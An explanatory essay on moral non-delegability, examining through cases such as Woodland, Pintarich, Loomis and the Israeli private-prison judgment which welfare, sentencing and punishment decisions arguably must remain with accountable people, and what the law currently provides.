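# Moral non-delegability: which decisions must stay with accountable people, and whether this can be taught

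## What it means for a decision to be non-delegable

Moral non-delegability is the claim that a person must make certain decisions, and answer for them, even when a machine or another party could reach the same answer or a better one. Lawyers have argued for centuries about which powers an official may delegate, and since the Victorian period English courts have held some people liable for work they gave to a contractor. The question now comes up every day because software that scores, ranks and drafts has made it easy to hand a decision over. People who call a decision "non-delegable" can mean any of three things, and an argument that works for one often fails for another.

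Suppose a welfare official has to decide whether to end someone's disability benefit. Somebody has to gather the facts from medical reports, earnings and the claimant's own account. Somebody has to predict whether the claimant could hold down a job over the coming year. Somebody then has to judge how much doubt to tolerate, whether a missed appointment should count against a person who was in pain that day, and how bad a wrong refusal is compared with a wrong payment. The official then decides, the office tells the claimant, and somebody answers for the result, perhaps before a tribunal. A contractor or a program could take on nearly any of these steps, at least in the sense of producing its usual output.

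Delegation means handing a task or a decision to another person, organisation or machine that then acts in one's place. It includes transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work, according to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how AI agents should pass tasks to one another and to people. Decision support is more limited, because a system supplies information, a score or a recommendation while a person formally decides.

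Whether someone is using decision support or delegating depends on what they do with the output. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use the term "delegation" only when someone adopts a machine's recommendation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less deliberation than before. By that test, an official who reads the file before looking at a fitness-for-work score is using decision support, while a colleague with the same job title and software who just looks at the score and signs has delegated.

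### Liability that stays when the work goes

The first claim is about liability for breach of what lawyers call a non-delegable duty. The UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) concerned a ten-year-old girl who suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. An independent contractor had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard. A body that hires an independent contractor is not ordinarily liable for the contractor's carelessness, so the education authority argued that it had owed the girl only reasonable care in what it did itself. The court held that, on the facts the girl's lawyers had pleaded, the authority had taken on a duty to ensure that the lessons were run carefully, whoever ran them. It left the question of whether anyone had been careless to a trial.

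Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, was explicit that the work in such cases "may well be delegable, and usually is". He was also worried about the exception swallowing the rule, and he listed five features that mark it off:

- The claimant is a child, a patient or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent.
- An earlier relationship puts the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and gives the defendant a positive duty to protect.
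- The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
- The defendant has handed over a function that is integral to the duty, along with the control over the claimant that goes with it.
- The contractor was negligent in that very function, and not in some side matter.

A prisoner would probably meet the second condition, but a benefit claimant living at home probably would not, since the department pays him but does not have him in its care. The legal doctrine is therefore considerably narrower than the moral idea named after it. The two share a structure in which someone can delegate all the work and still be answerable for it. But this structure does not limit who or what does the reasoning. A department that automated all its benefit decisions and promptly compensated every victim of an error would have fully met this kind of duty.

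### Decisions that nobody may hand over

Anyone who objects to that fully automated department needs a stronger claim, namely that morality or the constitution forbids handing over the decision itself. For the claimant, this is a right to a human decision, meaning that no machine alone may settle certain matters about them. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually explicit version. It describes a "non-delegable core" of government decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement about circumstances that no one could fully specify beforehand. One example is a single welfare determination. On this account, a human must be present in the act of deciding, and supervising from a distance or reviewing outputs afterwards is not enough.

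Engin and colleagues base their case on accountability, not on whether machines decide well or badly. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, by contrast, argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Improvements in the machines can weaken that kind of argument.

Answerability means being the person who can properly be asked to give reasons for a decision. Accountability means being answerable to a particular forum, such as a court, a parliament or an inspectorate, that can judge those reasons and impose consequences. Engin and colleagues use "answerable" in a weaker sense, for a system whose outputs people can log, inspect and audit, and they accept that software can meet this standard. But being sacked or overruled would mean nothing to software, and on their view a chain of authority that ends in software has no one at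 its end.

They answer three objections. The first is that humans wrote the rules, so whatever the system does under them is a human decision. They reply that decisions in the core are the ones the rules don't settle, and that writing a rule does not make someone the author of decisions in cases they never imagined. The second is that another AI system could oversee the first. They reply that this lengthens the chain of oversight without ending it in a person. The third, which they consider strongest, is that a well-built system can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy and easier to inspect and challenge. They concede this, but say such gains improve what the system does without affecting the question of who answers for it.

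That last reply is weaker than it looks. A minister answers for thousands of benefit decisions that she never sees, and Engin and colleagues describe this as the settled form of accountability in industrial-era government. If the accountable person did not have to take part in each decision then, accountability alone cannot require it now. The case for the ban seems to rest mainly on their reply about rules running out. If so, the ban is most convincing where the official has to weigh something, such as the missed appointment, and there is little reason to apply it when a benefit stops because the claimant has reached pension age. Engin and colleagues leave it to later work to draw the boundary within welfare, criminal justice and other fields.

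### Decisions that do not survive the handover

The third claim is that some decisions cannot be delegated at all, because the result is no longer a decision of that kind. An apology is an everyday example. A company can have software write and send a letter saying it is sorry, but if nobody at the company regrets anything, the letter is not an apology.

The same idea has come up in tax law. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), decided by the Federal Court of Australia, a taxpayer owed about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including roughly 335,000 in interest, which he had asked the tax office to waive. An officer entered some details into a computer template and, without reading the resulting letter, had it sent. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of about 839,000 dollars. Relying on the letter, the taxpayer borrowed from his bank and paid on time.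 In 2016 the office decided to waive only a small part of the interest. He argued that it had already made its decision in 2014 and could not decide again.

He lost, two judges to one. All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt. But the majority held that no decision on the interest had been made, because a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion and express it through an outward act, and the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), a commentary on the case, describes reaching a conclusion as a mental process. The statute's wording also supported the majority. The statute lets the Commissioner waive interest if "satisfied", for instance, that doing so would be fair and reasonable, and there was no sign that anyone had been satisfied of this or any other ground.

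Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought this picture of deciding might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He pointed out that Australian departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and that in some statutes Parliament had let a computer's output count as an agency's decision. He would have asked whether the letter resulted from the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would regard it as a decision.

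The dissent exposes two weaknesses in the majority's view. First, if Parliament can stipulate that a program's output counts as a decision, then the law requires a mind only for as long as the current definition stands. Second, the majority's view protected the tax office from its own letter, to the detriment of the person who had relied on it, so requiring a mind may not protect citizens from machines. The majority did call the facts quite unusual, and accepted that their account of deciding might not suit every legal issue. The moral claim that a decision requires a mind is harder to legislate away. If a benefit may end only when ending it is fair to the particular claimant, then somebody has to have found it fair, and a law that treats a program's output as a decision cannot supply that finding.

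The three claims reserve different steps of the benefit decision:

| Step | Liability stays | No one may hand it over | No one can hand it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather the facts | free to go | free to go | free to go |
| Predict | free to go | free to go, if the official does not simply defer | free to go |
| Weigh | free to go | reserved | reserved |
| Decide | free to go | reserved | reserved |
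| Tell the claimant | free to go | free to go | free to go, if the letter carries a conclusion someone reached |
| Answer for it | reserved | reserved | left open |

### When the delegate is a machine

Under an old maxim of public law, *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate may not delegate further. The reasoning is that whoever conferred the power chose a particular office or person to exercise it and did not consider others an adequate substitute. Courts treat the maxim as a presumption that a statute can displace, and modern administration could hardly run otherwise. In the Australian case, the statute gave the Commissioner of Taxation the power to waive interest. The Commissioner had delegated it to a Deputy Commissioner, and an authorised officer in Hobart acted in the Deputy Commissioner's name, so a human being was responsible at each step.

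Whether a program counts as a further link depends on how we describe it. If it is a tool, like a typewriter, the officer has passed nothing on and the maxim doesn't apply. If it weighs the decision itself, the officer has handed the power to something the legislature never chose. Scholars of administrative law are still working on this; *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) lists nondelegation among the doctrines that an agency's use of AI may fail to meet. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related danger in long chains of delegation. People who accept an authority develop a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they carry out without moral scrutiny, and an AI system that complies with whatever doesn't trigger its safety filters behaves similarly. In a chain of such systems, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass a long way down.

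The larger difference is what happens when things go wrong. A human assessor asked whether to end a benefit can refuse the task, explain her recommendation at a hearing, and lose her post. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that delegation to doctors or lawyers is partial, open to challenge and subject to professional liability, whereas delegation to a language model may be none of these. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) concludes that only humans should be held to account, on the premise that the purpose of accountability is to maintain or improve a society. Yet in experiments cited by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, participants blamed an algorithm that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed a human judge. Lima and colleagues worry that systems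 that explain themselves will attract even more of this blame and draw it away from the developers.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the underlying problem, the "responsibility gap", in 2004. A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems that nobody can fairly be held responsible, because no person controlled or foresaw what the machine did. Matthias was writing about learning systems. *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (Khomkhunsorn, 2025) quotes his argument that with such systems "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. For example, a program that learns from past files might start ending the benefits of people with fluctuating illnesses, based on a pattern that neither its designers nor the department had anticipated. A claimant could then lose their rent money even though the official followed procedure and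 the designers worked carefully.

Philosophers disagree about this gap. Some accept it as permanent. Others think it is real but would fill it by assigning responsibility to designers, operators or some human-machine unit. A third group denies that there is a gap, since people chose to build and use the system. Khomkhunsorn largely agrees with the third group about blame. He argues that Matthias demanded full and direct control where partial, indirect control is enough, and that some harms are accidents for which no one deserves blame. He is more concerned that people working with such systems stop experiencing the outcomes as their own and no longer feel obliged to explain them. That emphasis seems right for the benefit office, where the department clearly chose to use the program and the danger is that an official will sincerely say the system made the decision.

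Meaningful human control is the usual name for what would prevent this. On the best-known account (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), it has two conditions. The system's behaviour must track the relevant human reasons, and the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for it. Having a human in the process guarantees neither condition. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a personnel officer who rates applicants with software she has had too little training to understand. Her managers encourage her to use it and leave her no time for anything else. If asked for her reasons, she can truthfully say that the rating looked like the fairest method available. That answer should not satisfy a reasonable listener, because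 she doesn't know that the software is unsuited to this post. But it would be unfair to blame only her, since her managers set her working conditions.

### How much delegation there is

Engin and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that human oversight is increasingly nominal in AI-assisted decisions on bail, immigration, welfare eligibility and child protection, but they gave no measurement of this trend. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, who reviewed the evidence on private life in June 2026, were more cautious. Growing numbers of people consult AI systems about health, law, money and personal troubles, and younger people seem more willing to do so. But most of the studies record intentions, willingness, adoption or self-reports, and few observe people relying on AI for important decisions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno conclude that nobody can yet tell how often people delegate decisions in their strict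 sense of the term.

Even a large number of users is poor evidence of delegation, because people under-use and reject automated advice as well as over-trusting it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow such advice against other available evidence, is only one of the patterns researchers have found. The long-run effect on people who delegate is even less certain. Some philosophers fear moral deskilling, a loss of moral perception and judgement through lack of practice, but Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno found almost no systematic study of how repeated delegation to language models affects a person's capacity to deliberate.

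### What a lesson could aim at

If some decisions ought to stay with people, those people have to be able to recognise and keep them. In the 1980s, the American psychologist James Rest proposed that moral action takes four things: noticing that a situation has a moral side, judging what ought to be done, being motivated to put that ahead of other aims, and carrying it through. He thought of these as separate skills. A person who reasons well about a dilemma in a seminar can fail to notice the same dilemma at work.

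In the benefit office, noticing means seeing that the score already includes a decision about how a missed appointment counts. Judging means working out whether it should count that way for this claimant. Motivation means caring more about the answer than about the day's quota or a supervisor's approval. Carrying through means overriding the recommendation, writing down why, and standing by the decision when questioned. A teacher could aim to improve any of these, but a course that improves one may not improve the others.

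The fifth condition is that the official has the authority to keep the payment running and enough time to read the file, which training cannot provide. Loi and Spielkamp's personnel officer, for example, lacked the time.

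## Criminal sentencing and the right to a human decision

A judge who passes a criminal sentence decides how much of another person's life the state will take. Probation and parole departments were the first to use tools that predict reoffending, and American judges later began to see the results at sentencing. The best-known challenge to this practice came in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016.

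### The Loomis case

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied any part in the shooting but admitted driving the same car later that evening. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The state dropped the other three on the understanding that the judge could still take them into account.

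A corrections officer then prepared the background report that judges receive before sentencing, and attached a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a tool that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. It uses the person's criminal file and an interview, and compares the person with a group with similar histories. It gives a bar chart with scores from one to ten for the risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. Loomis's scores were high on all three.

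The report included a caution that risk scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as sentencing factors. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

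Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on three grounds. He argued that he could not check whether the score was accurate because Northpointe kept its method secret, that he had not received an individual sentence because the score described a group, and that the tool took his gender into account. His expert witness testified that the judge could not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge answered that he had used the scores to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them.

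The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), sets out the reasoning. Loomis could check the public records and interview answers that went into the score, even if he couldn't see the formula. Including gender made the tool more accurate. And a sentence was still individual as long as the judge was free to disagree with the score. But the court also limited what judges may do. A risk score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence. Judges may use scores to decide who is eligible for a diversion programme and what terms to attach to probation, according to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*. Every background report that includes a COMPAS score must also carry five warnings:

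- Northpointe treats its method as proprietary, so nobody can tell the court how it calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular person as high-risk.
- The tool relies on a national sample, and nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Studies had raised questions about whether it rates a disproportionate number of minority offenders as higher-risk.
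- Northpointe developed it for decisions that the Department of Corrections makes after sentencing.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson concurred in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, but she wanted judges to put "a meaningful process of reasoning" about such tools on the record. She also complained that the court had struggled to understand COMPAS but refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

The court's central rule, that a score may not be "determinative", is hard to apply. Suppose the other factors in a case are evenly balanced and a high score leads the judge to choose prison. If the score was determinative, judges may use scores only when they don't change the sentence, and there is little point in showing them. If it was not, defendants have a right to a judge who has some other reasons, which is much less than a right to have a person work out the sentence. The court probably meant the weaker rule,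 since it relied on the trial judge's statement that independent factors supported his view of the scores.

### What a score leaves undecided

A short calculation shows why even a very good risk score is not yet a decision. Suppose a judge has to choose between detaining someone and releasing them, and wants to keep the expected harm as low as possible. Let p be the chance that the person will reoffend if released, Cd the cost of detaining someone who would have been harmless, and Cr the cost of releasing someone who reoffends. Detention is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Cd. The expected cost of release is p × Cr. Detention therefore has the lower expected cost when

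p > Cd / (Cd + Cr).

If wrongly detaining someone is as bad as wrongly releasing them, the threshold for detention is a 0.5 probability of reoffending. If wrongful detention is four times as bad, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. Suppose a person has a score of 0.6. If each mistake has a harm of 1, detention has an expected harm of 0.4 and release 0.6, so the judge detains. With the four-to-one ratio, the expected harm of detention rises to 1.6 while that of release stays at 0.6, so the judge releases the same person. Better data about reoffending might change the score, but it can't determine how much worse one mistake is than the other.

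An infallible predictor would make the ratio irrelevant to this choice, because every p would be 0 or 1. COMPAS is far from infallible, and it doesn't even supply p, since its one-to-ten scale ranks a person against a group and doesn't give the chance that this person will reoffend. The formula also leaves out everything about the past. As the Wisconsin court noted, sentencing has several purposes, and only some of them concern reoffending. A judge may think six years is too long for fleeing a traffic officer, however dangerous the driver is.

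Value choices also get into a score before any judge sees it, because someone has to decide how to distribute its errors. The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), gives the example of a bank that builds a credit model to avoid bad loans and accepts that it will turn away some reliable borrowers. The model works as intended but is less accurate than it could be. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who committed no further crimes, COMPAS had labeled black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. The tool's owner rejects many of the criticisms, and Susienka notes that much depends on which conception of fairness one applies.

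This doesn't prove that a judge has to make the choice, or that it has to be made anew for each defendant. A legislature could fix the ratio at four to one and have programmers build it in. Whether only a public body has the authority to punish is a separate question about democracy. Showing that the judge must decide requires an argument about what she owes the defendant.

### Bearing the weight of a sentence

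Susienka argues that a judge should decide the sentence even if a machine would arrive at exactly the same one. Her argument starts from the relationship between judge and defendant, in which the judge has duties of justice and respect, much as a doctor has duties towards a patient. One of these is what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect in 1977, the respect that people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. A judge shows it by seeing the defendant as her moral equal and as someone who is vulnerable to her at that moment.

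Susienka then claims that nobody can show this respect without taking responsibility for the decision. Someone has to endorse the sentence for this particular person, knowing what it will do to his life, and face the consequences of the sentence even when it is correct. This is what she means by bearing the moral weight. An AI system may pursue goals and respond to its surroundings, but in her view it cannot take responsibility in this sense, because it lacks self-consciousness, emotion and the human vulnerability from which compassion can grow. An official who only reports the system's output does not take responsibility either, because the official has not endorsed anything. The defendant therefore receives no recognition, even if every expert agrees with the sentence.

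The last part of the argument concerns the dignity of the people who hand decisions over. Susienka borrows the idea of "effective responsibility" from the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracies decline when people stop feeling that their own contribution matters. When a judge has to apply a harsh law to a person she can see, she has a reason to ask whether the law should be so harsh. If software applies the law, she loses that reason to question it, and over time people may come to believe they have nothing to contribute.

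Susienka overstates some of this in writing that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", and that she deserves a judgement about her own case rather than a report about people like her. A judge who expects a man with four convictions to offend again is also reasoning from what similar people have done. The claim about endorsement is stronger because it holds no matter how the prediction was made.

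She makes an exception for a defendant who would prefer an AI judge, for instance because his country's courts have long treated people like him unfairly. This exception is consistent with her argument about recognition respect, which the judge owes him and which the defendant can presumably waive. It fits less well with her argument about the decider's dignity, because he cannot waive what the judge or the public would lose. If the second argument is as serious as the first, the defendant's consent should not be enough to justify using an AI judge.

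### Answering for a sentence

The philosopher John Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, relies less on what the judge experiences. He considers AI systems that would replace appeal judges altogether, and deliberately picks a test that favours the machine, the rule of law in a narrow sense. This requires, among other things, that officials actually apply the rules announced in advance. Human beings do badly at this. In one American study he cites, asylum applications went to judges at random, and one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants while another admitted 88 per cent.

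Tasioulas then argues that it matters whether officials follow announced rules because people have rational autonomy, the capacity to step back from their inclinations, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on the result. Citizens can weigh the law among those reasons only if judges later decide on the basis of that same law. A machine could produce the results the law requires without basing them on the law. One image classifier, for example, distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. Lex Machina predicts the outcome of patent cases from data such as the names of the judges and law firms. If such a system decided a case and a second program then wrote a legal justification, the litigant would receive reasons that had played no part in the decision.

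Engineers might solve that problem, perhaps by returning to programs whose rules people can read. Tasioulas thinks a difference in answerability would remain. A human judge commits herself to the law, to deciding in accordance with it, and to this decision as the one it supports. She can therefore take responsibility for the sentence, and the defendant can ask her to justify it. An AI system makes no such commitments. The people who designed and deployed it are answerable to everyone it affects for the system as a whole, but none of them considered this defendant's case and committed themselves to the decision.

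Tasioulas adds an argument from reciprocity. The judge and the citizen are guided by the same law and use the same capacity for reasoning to follow it. In a trial, the defendant can argue that he kept within the law, and the judge can show in her reasons that she considered his argument. Tasioulas compares this with two doctors in Plato's *Laws*. One treats free citizens, and explains the illness and persuades them before prescribing. The other treats slaves by trial and error and tells them nothing.

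Some defendants seem to value being sentenced by a human. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even when they know the judge might make more errors. Dhami disagrees with them. Tasioulas takes their preference as a sign of a real value, but he leaves open how many extra errors that value would justify. He does not call for a general ban on automated sentencing. India's courts have a backlog of 30 million cases and Brazil's 100 million, and the people in those cases are given no reasons while they wait.

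### The right to a better decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq examined four possible grounds for such a right: the accuracy of human decisions, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the demand that the state act in a reasoned and individual way, and harm to third parties. He concluded that none of them justifies the right in general. Another law professor, Cary Coglianese, agrees in *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), published in The Regulatory Review, and concludes that people should have a right to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it.

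On accuracy, Huq argues that machines often make fewer errors overall than most human deciders. Coglianese adds that engineers can in principle correct a program's bias mathematically, whereas a judge's bias can be very hard to remove. On reasons, Huq points out that officials often give none. A police officer who stops someone in the street doesn't usually explain herself in writing, and the US Supreme Court rejects most appeals without comment. On dignity, Huq argues that a machine's impersonal treatment could be less humiliating than a crowded court, where a powerful stranger airs a defendant's faults in public, ranks him within minutes and may simply dislike him. He suspects that our children may find such treatment by machines ordinary.

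Requiring human decisions can also cause harm. In 2018, after pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for finding dangerous water pipes, and the human decisions that replaced it had a far lower hit rate. In *Automation Rights* (2024), the legal scholar Orly Lobel finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist more strongly on a human as the stakes rise, despite considerable evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields.

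Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In the narrow statistical sense, a score is well calibrated if, for example, about 60 per cent of people who score 0.6 go on to reoffend. Huq's broader meaning also includes due process, privacy and equality.

These replies work well against anyone who assumes that human courts are dignified places. They have less force against Tasioulas, who says that human judges can at least realise the values he describes, and that we can sensibly hope for this from people but not from machines. When a hurried judge humiliates defendants, that is a reason to give her more time as well as a reason to replace her. The street-stop argument is also weak, because an official's failure to give reasons does not show that she owes none, and a six-year sentence calls for more explanation than a rejected appeal.

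The larger difficulty is that "better" needs a standard. One system can predict reoffending better than another, but whether it is better to detain or release a person who scores 0.6 depends on how someone has weighed the harm of detaining a person who would not reoffend against the harm of releasing one who would. Huq accepts, in Coglianese's account, that machines may not perform as well as people on fundamental value choices. Much of sentencing consists of such choices. He could still let a legislature make them once for everybody. This seems acceptable for the part of a sentence that aims to prevent crime, and it would at least make the weighting public. It is much less convincing for the part that expresses what a particular person deserves, because the facts that bear on desert are too varied for anyone to weigh in advance.

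### If the judge only signs

Imagine a system that is more accurate and less biased than any judge, and a judge who reads its proposed sentence and signs it. The grounds for a human decision fare quite differently:

| Ground for a human decision | Does it survive a better machine? | Does the signature satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| People make fewer errors | No | Only if the judge also checks the sentence |
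| Legal reasons produce the result | Yes, unless the system really decides on legal grounds | No, the judge's reasons played no part |
| A person answers for this sentence | Yes | In form, since she can be questioned but has little to say |
| Judge and defendant reason under the same law | Yes | No, she has not engaged with his argument |
| The defendant receives recognition respect | Yes | No, she is reporting an output |
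| Deciding preserves the decider's own dignity | Yes | No, she has stopped exercising her judgement |

Susienka expects that many overseers would end up in this position, because psychology and institutional pressure make people reluctant to override a system. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe compared such people to "moral crumple zones" that absorb the blame for something they only partly control.

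Anyone who accepts these arguments also has to criticise a good deal of sentencing that involves no computer. The overwhelming majority of American defendants plead guilty, and the background report then supplies most of what the judge knows about them. A judge who adopts the report's recommendation without thinking about the defendant fails him in the same way as one who signs a machine's proposal. These philosophers are therefore defending a right to a decision that a person has thought through, which is a stricter requirement than a human decision.

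### What the law gives people

*The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes three forms of the legal right: to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, to opt out in favour of a human, and to have machines excluded from certain decisions. The African Union, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed some version of the right.

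The best-known provision is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with three exceptions. As *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) notes, it also gives them an explicit right to contest such decisions. Article 22 would not have helped Loomis, because a judge sentenced him and so the decision was not solely automated. Huq points out that the regulation also excludes criminal and security investigations.

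British law is now more specific about the human's part. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", according to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025). That could include decisions that a person merely signs. However, a minister can define what is meaningful, and critics complain that the test is ambiguous and rewards token involvement. Canada comes closer to excluding machines. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that for federal systems in the two highest impact categories, a human must intervene at specific points and make the final decision.

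A right to human review can cover more decisions than a ban on full automation. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) quotes the academics Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, who want human review whenever AI has assisted a decision, even if a person made it. Loomis did get human review from his state's highest court, but he did not get the formula. The EU's Court of Justice has more recently required explanations that let people verify a decision's accuracy and the causal link between the method and the result. This is close to what Tasioulas asks for, and it might have given Loomis much of what he wanted.

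The forms also suit different arguments. An opt-out suits recognition respect, because it lets the defendant choose whether a machine decides his case. A right to contest the decision gives him someone who will answer for it, but only after the machine has decided. Only exclusion protects the judge's habit of judging, and it denies the machine to defendants who would prefer it. All three are harder to apply when a person and a program reach a decision together, and the conference paper predicts that such hybrids will become more common. Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026), in a paper also called *The Right to a Human Decision*, argues that Article 22 has failed on all of its rationales, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law should look for other ways to foster human agency.

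### What judges did with risk scores

The Wisconsin court hoped its warnings would make judges appropriately sceptical, but the Harvard comment on *State v. Loomis* predicted that they would not. The warning about race mentions "questions" without naming the studies or saying how serious their findings were, so a judge cannot tell how far to discount a score. She usually can't evaluate the tool herself. She is also under pressure from the wider system to use it, and a score she has already seen can anchor her own estimate without her noticing.

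Field studies of other American risk tools found a somewhat different pattern. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly, and over time the judges returned to their earlier habits. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In 2023, Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which giving a judge a pretrial risk score had little overall effect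 on the judge's decisions.

None of these studies tested the Loomis warnings, so they don't show whether the warnings changed any defendant's sentence. They are evidence that judges won't always follow a tool's recommendations, at least when the scores are simple and the judges are used to deciding for themselves. They also give reason to doubt that giving judges better predictions will lead to better results.

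The Virginia judges departed from the scores most clearly in the cases of young defendants, whom they treated leniently despite a high risk of reoffending. Youth is a traditional reason for leniency, because many people consider the young less to blame for what they do, though this leniency would be a mistake if sentencing were only about prediction. Being young both raises a defendant's risk score and lowers the punishment they deserve, and the judges had to decide which mattered more.

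## Private prisons, AI ministers and decisions that belong to the public

While a prisoner serves his sentence, other people decide when guards may search him and whether to put him in isolation. In 2004 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, passed a law that would have given a company these powers in one new prison. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 2009. Arguments about AI often merge the question of whether a person must decide with the question of whether the public must decide through its own officials. This case separates them, because people would have made the company's decisions too.

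### The Israeli prison judgment

The judgment, *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009), concerned what would have been Israel's first privately run prison. The state's own prisons were overcrowded and run-down. The Jerusalem Post's *Can a private company be allowed the government's unusual right* reported that in November 2005 the government signed a contract with a consortium headed by the businessman Lev Levayev to build and run a prison for 800 people near Beersheba. The human rights division of a law college in Ramat Gan and a retired senior prison officer asked the Supreme Court to strike down the law permitting the prison. They argued that giving imprisonment powers to a company violated inmates' rights in itself. Separately, they predicted that a private prison would violate those rights more often than a state prison.

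Eight of the nine judges found the law unconstitutional. Chief Justice Dorit Beinisch objected that it would transfer "basic law enforcement and imprisonment powers of the state" to a profit-making corporation, according to JURIST's *Israel Supreme Court bans for-profit prisons* (2009). The majority held that a company violates a prisoner's rights to dignity and liberty under Israel's Basic Law when its employees exercise the state's power over the prisoner. They found that the money the state hoped to save did not justify this harm, as The Jerusalem Post's *High Court prohibits privately run prison* explained. One contractor's chairman said the companies had already spent 235 million shekels on the building.

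Justice Edmond Levy dissented. He thought the challenge was premature because the prison had not opened and nobody could yet know how it would treat its inmates.

The majority's reasoning is open to a similar complaint. On one reading, the judges thought that a profit-making company's culture makes abuse of power more likely. That is a claim about consequences. In *The Israeli Supreme Court Decision to Invalidate Prison Privatization*, Medina calls the Court's analysis "profoundly non-empirical" because it assumed what privatisation would lead to. Dozens of countries had private prisons that could have supplied evidence. In the published version, *Constitutional limits to privatization* (2010), Medina accepts that the outcome can be justified but would have preferred a constitutional rule against privatising "core" government powers.

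A rule against delegating core state powers would have been firmer than the judgment. A court that weighs rights against savings has to allow that a large enough saving could justify a private prison, and if the objection is to profit, a charity could run one. The rule would exclude both possibilities, but someone would then have to explain why imprisonment is a core power and road repair isn't.

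### Why it matters who punishes

The legal philosophers Dorfman and Harel (2024) offer an explanation in *Inherently Public Goods*, arguing that private parties cannot provide some goods even in principle. Their main examples are criminal punishment and war. People who argue about privatisation usually compare results instead, with one side praising the efficiency of companies and the other the accountability of public bodies.

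Suppose a shopkeeper catches a thief, gives him a fair hearing in the back room and locks him in the cellar for the three months a court would have imposed. The thief loses the same amount of liberty, but most people would say the shopkeeper has kidnapped him. Criminal punishment expresses a community's judgement that someone did wrong, and one citizen has no standing to express that judgement for everyone else. On this view, punishment is like an apology, which also fails if the wrong party makes it.

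A state can act only through individuals, so Dorfman and Harel need a test for when an individual's act counts as the state's. They say the person must be a public official, meaning an agent who defers to the state's judgements. A guard acts for the state when he applies the disciplinary code even though he thinks it too lenient. If he instead keeps a prisoner in isolation for an extra week because he finds the man's crime disgusting, he replaces the state's judgement with his own, and the prisoner is at the guard's mercy.

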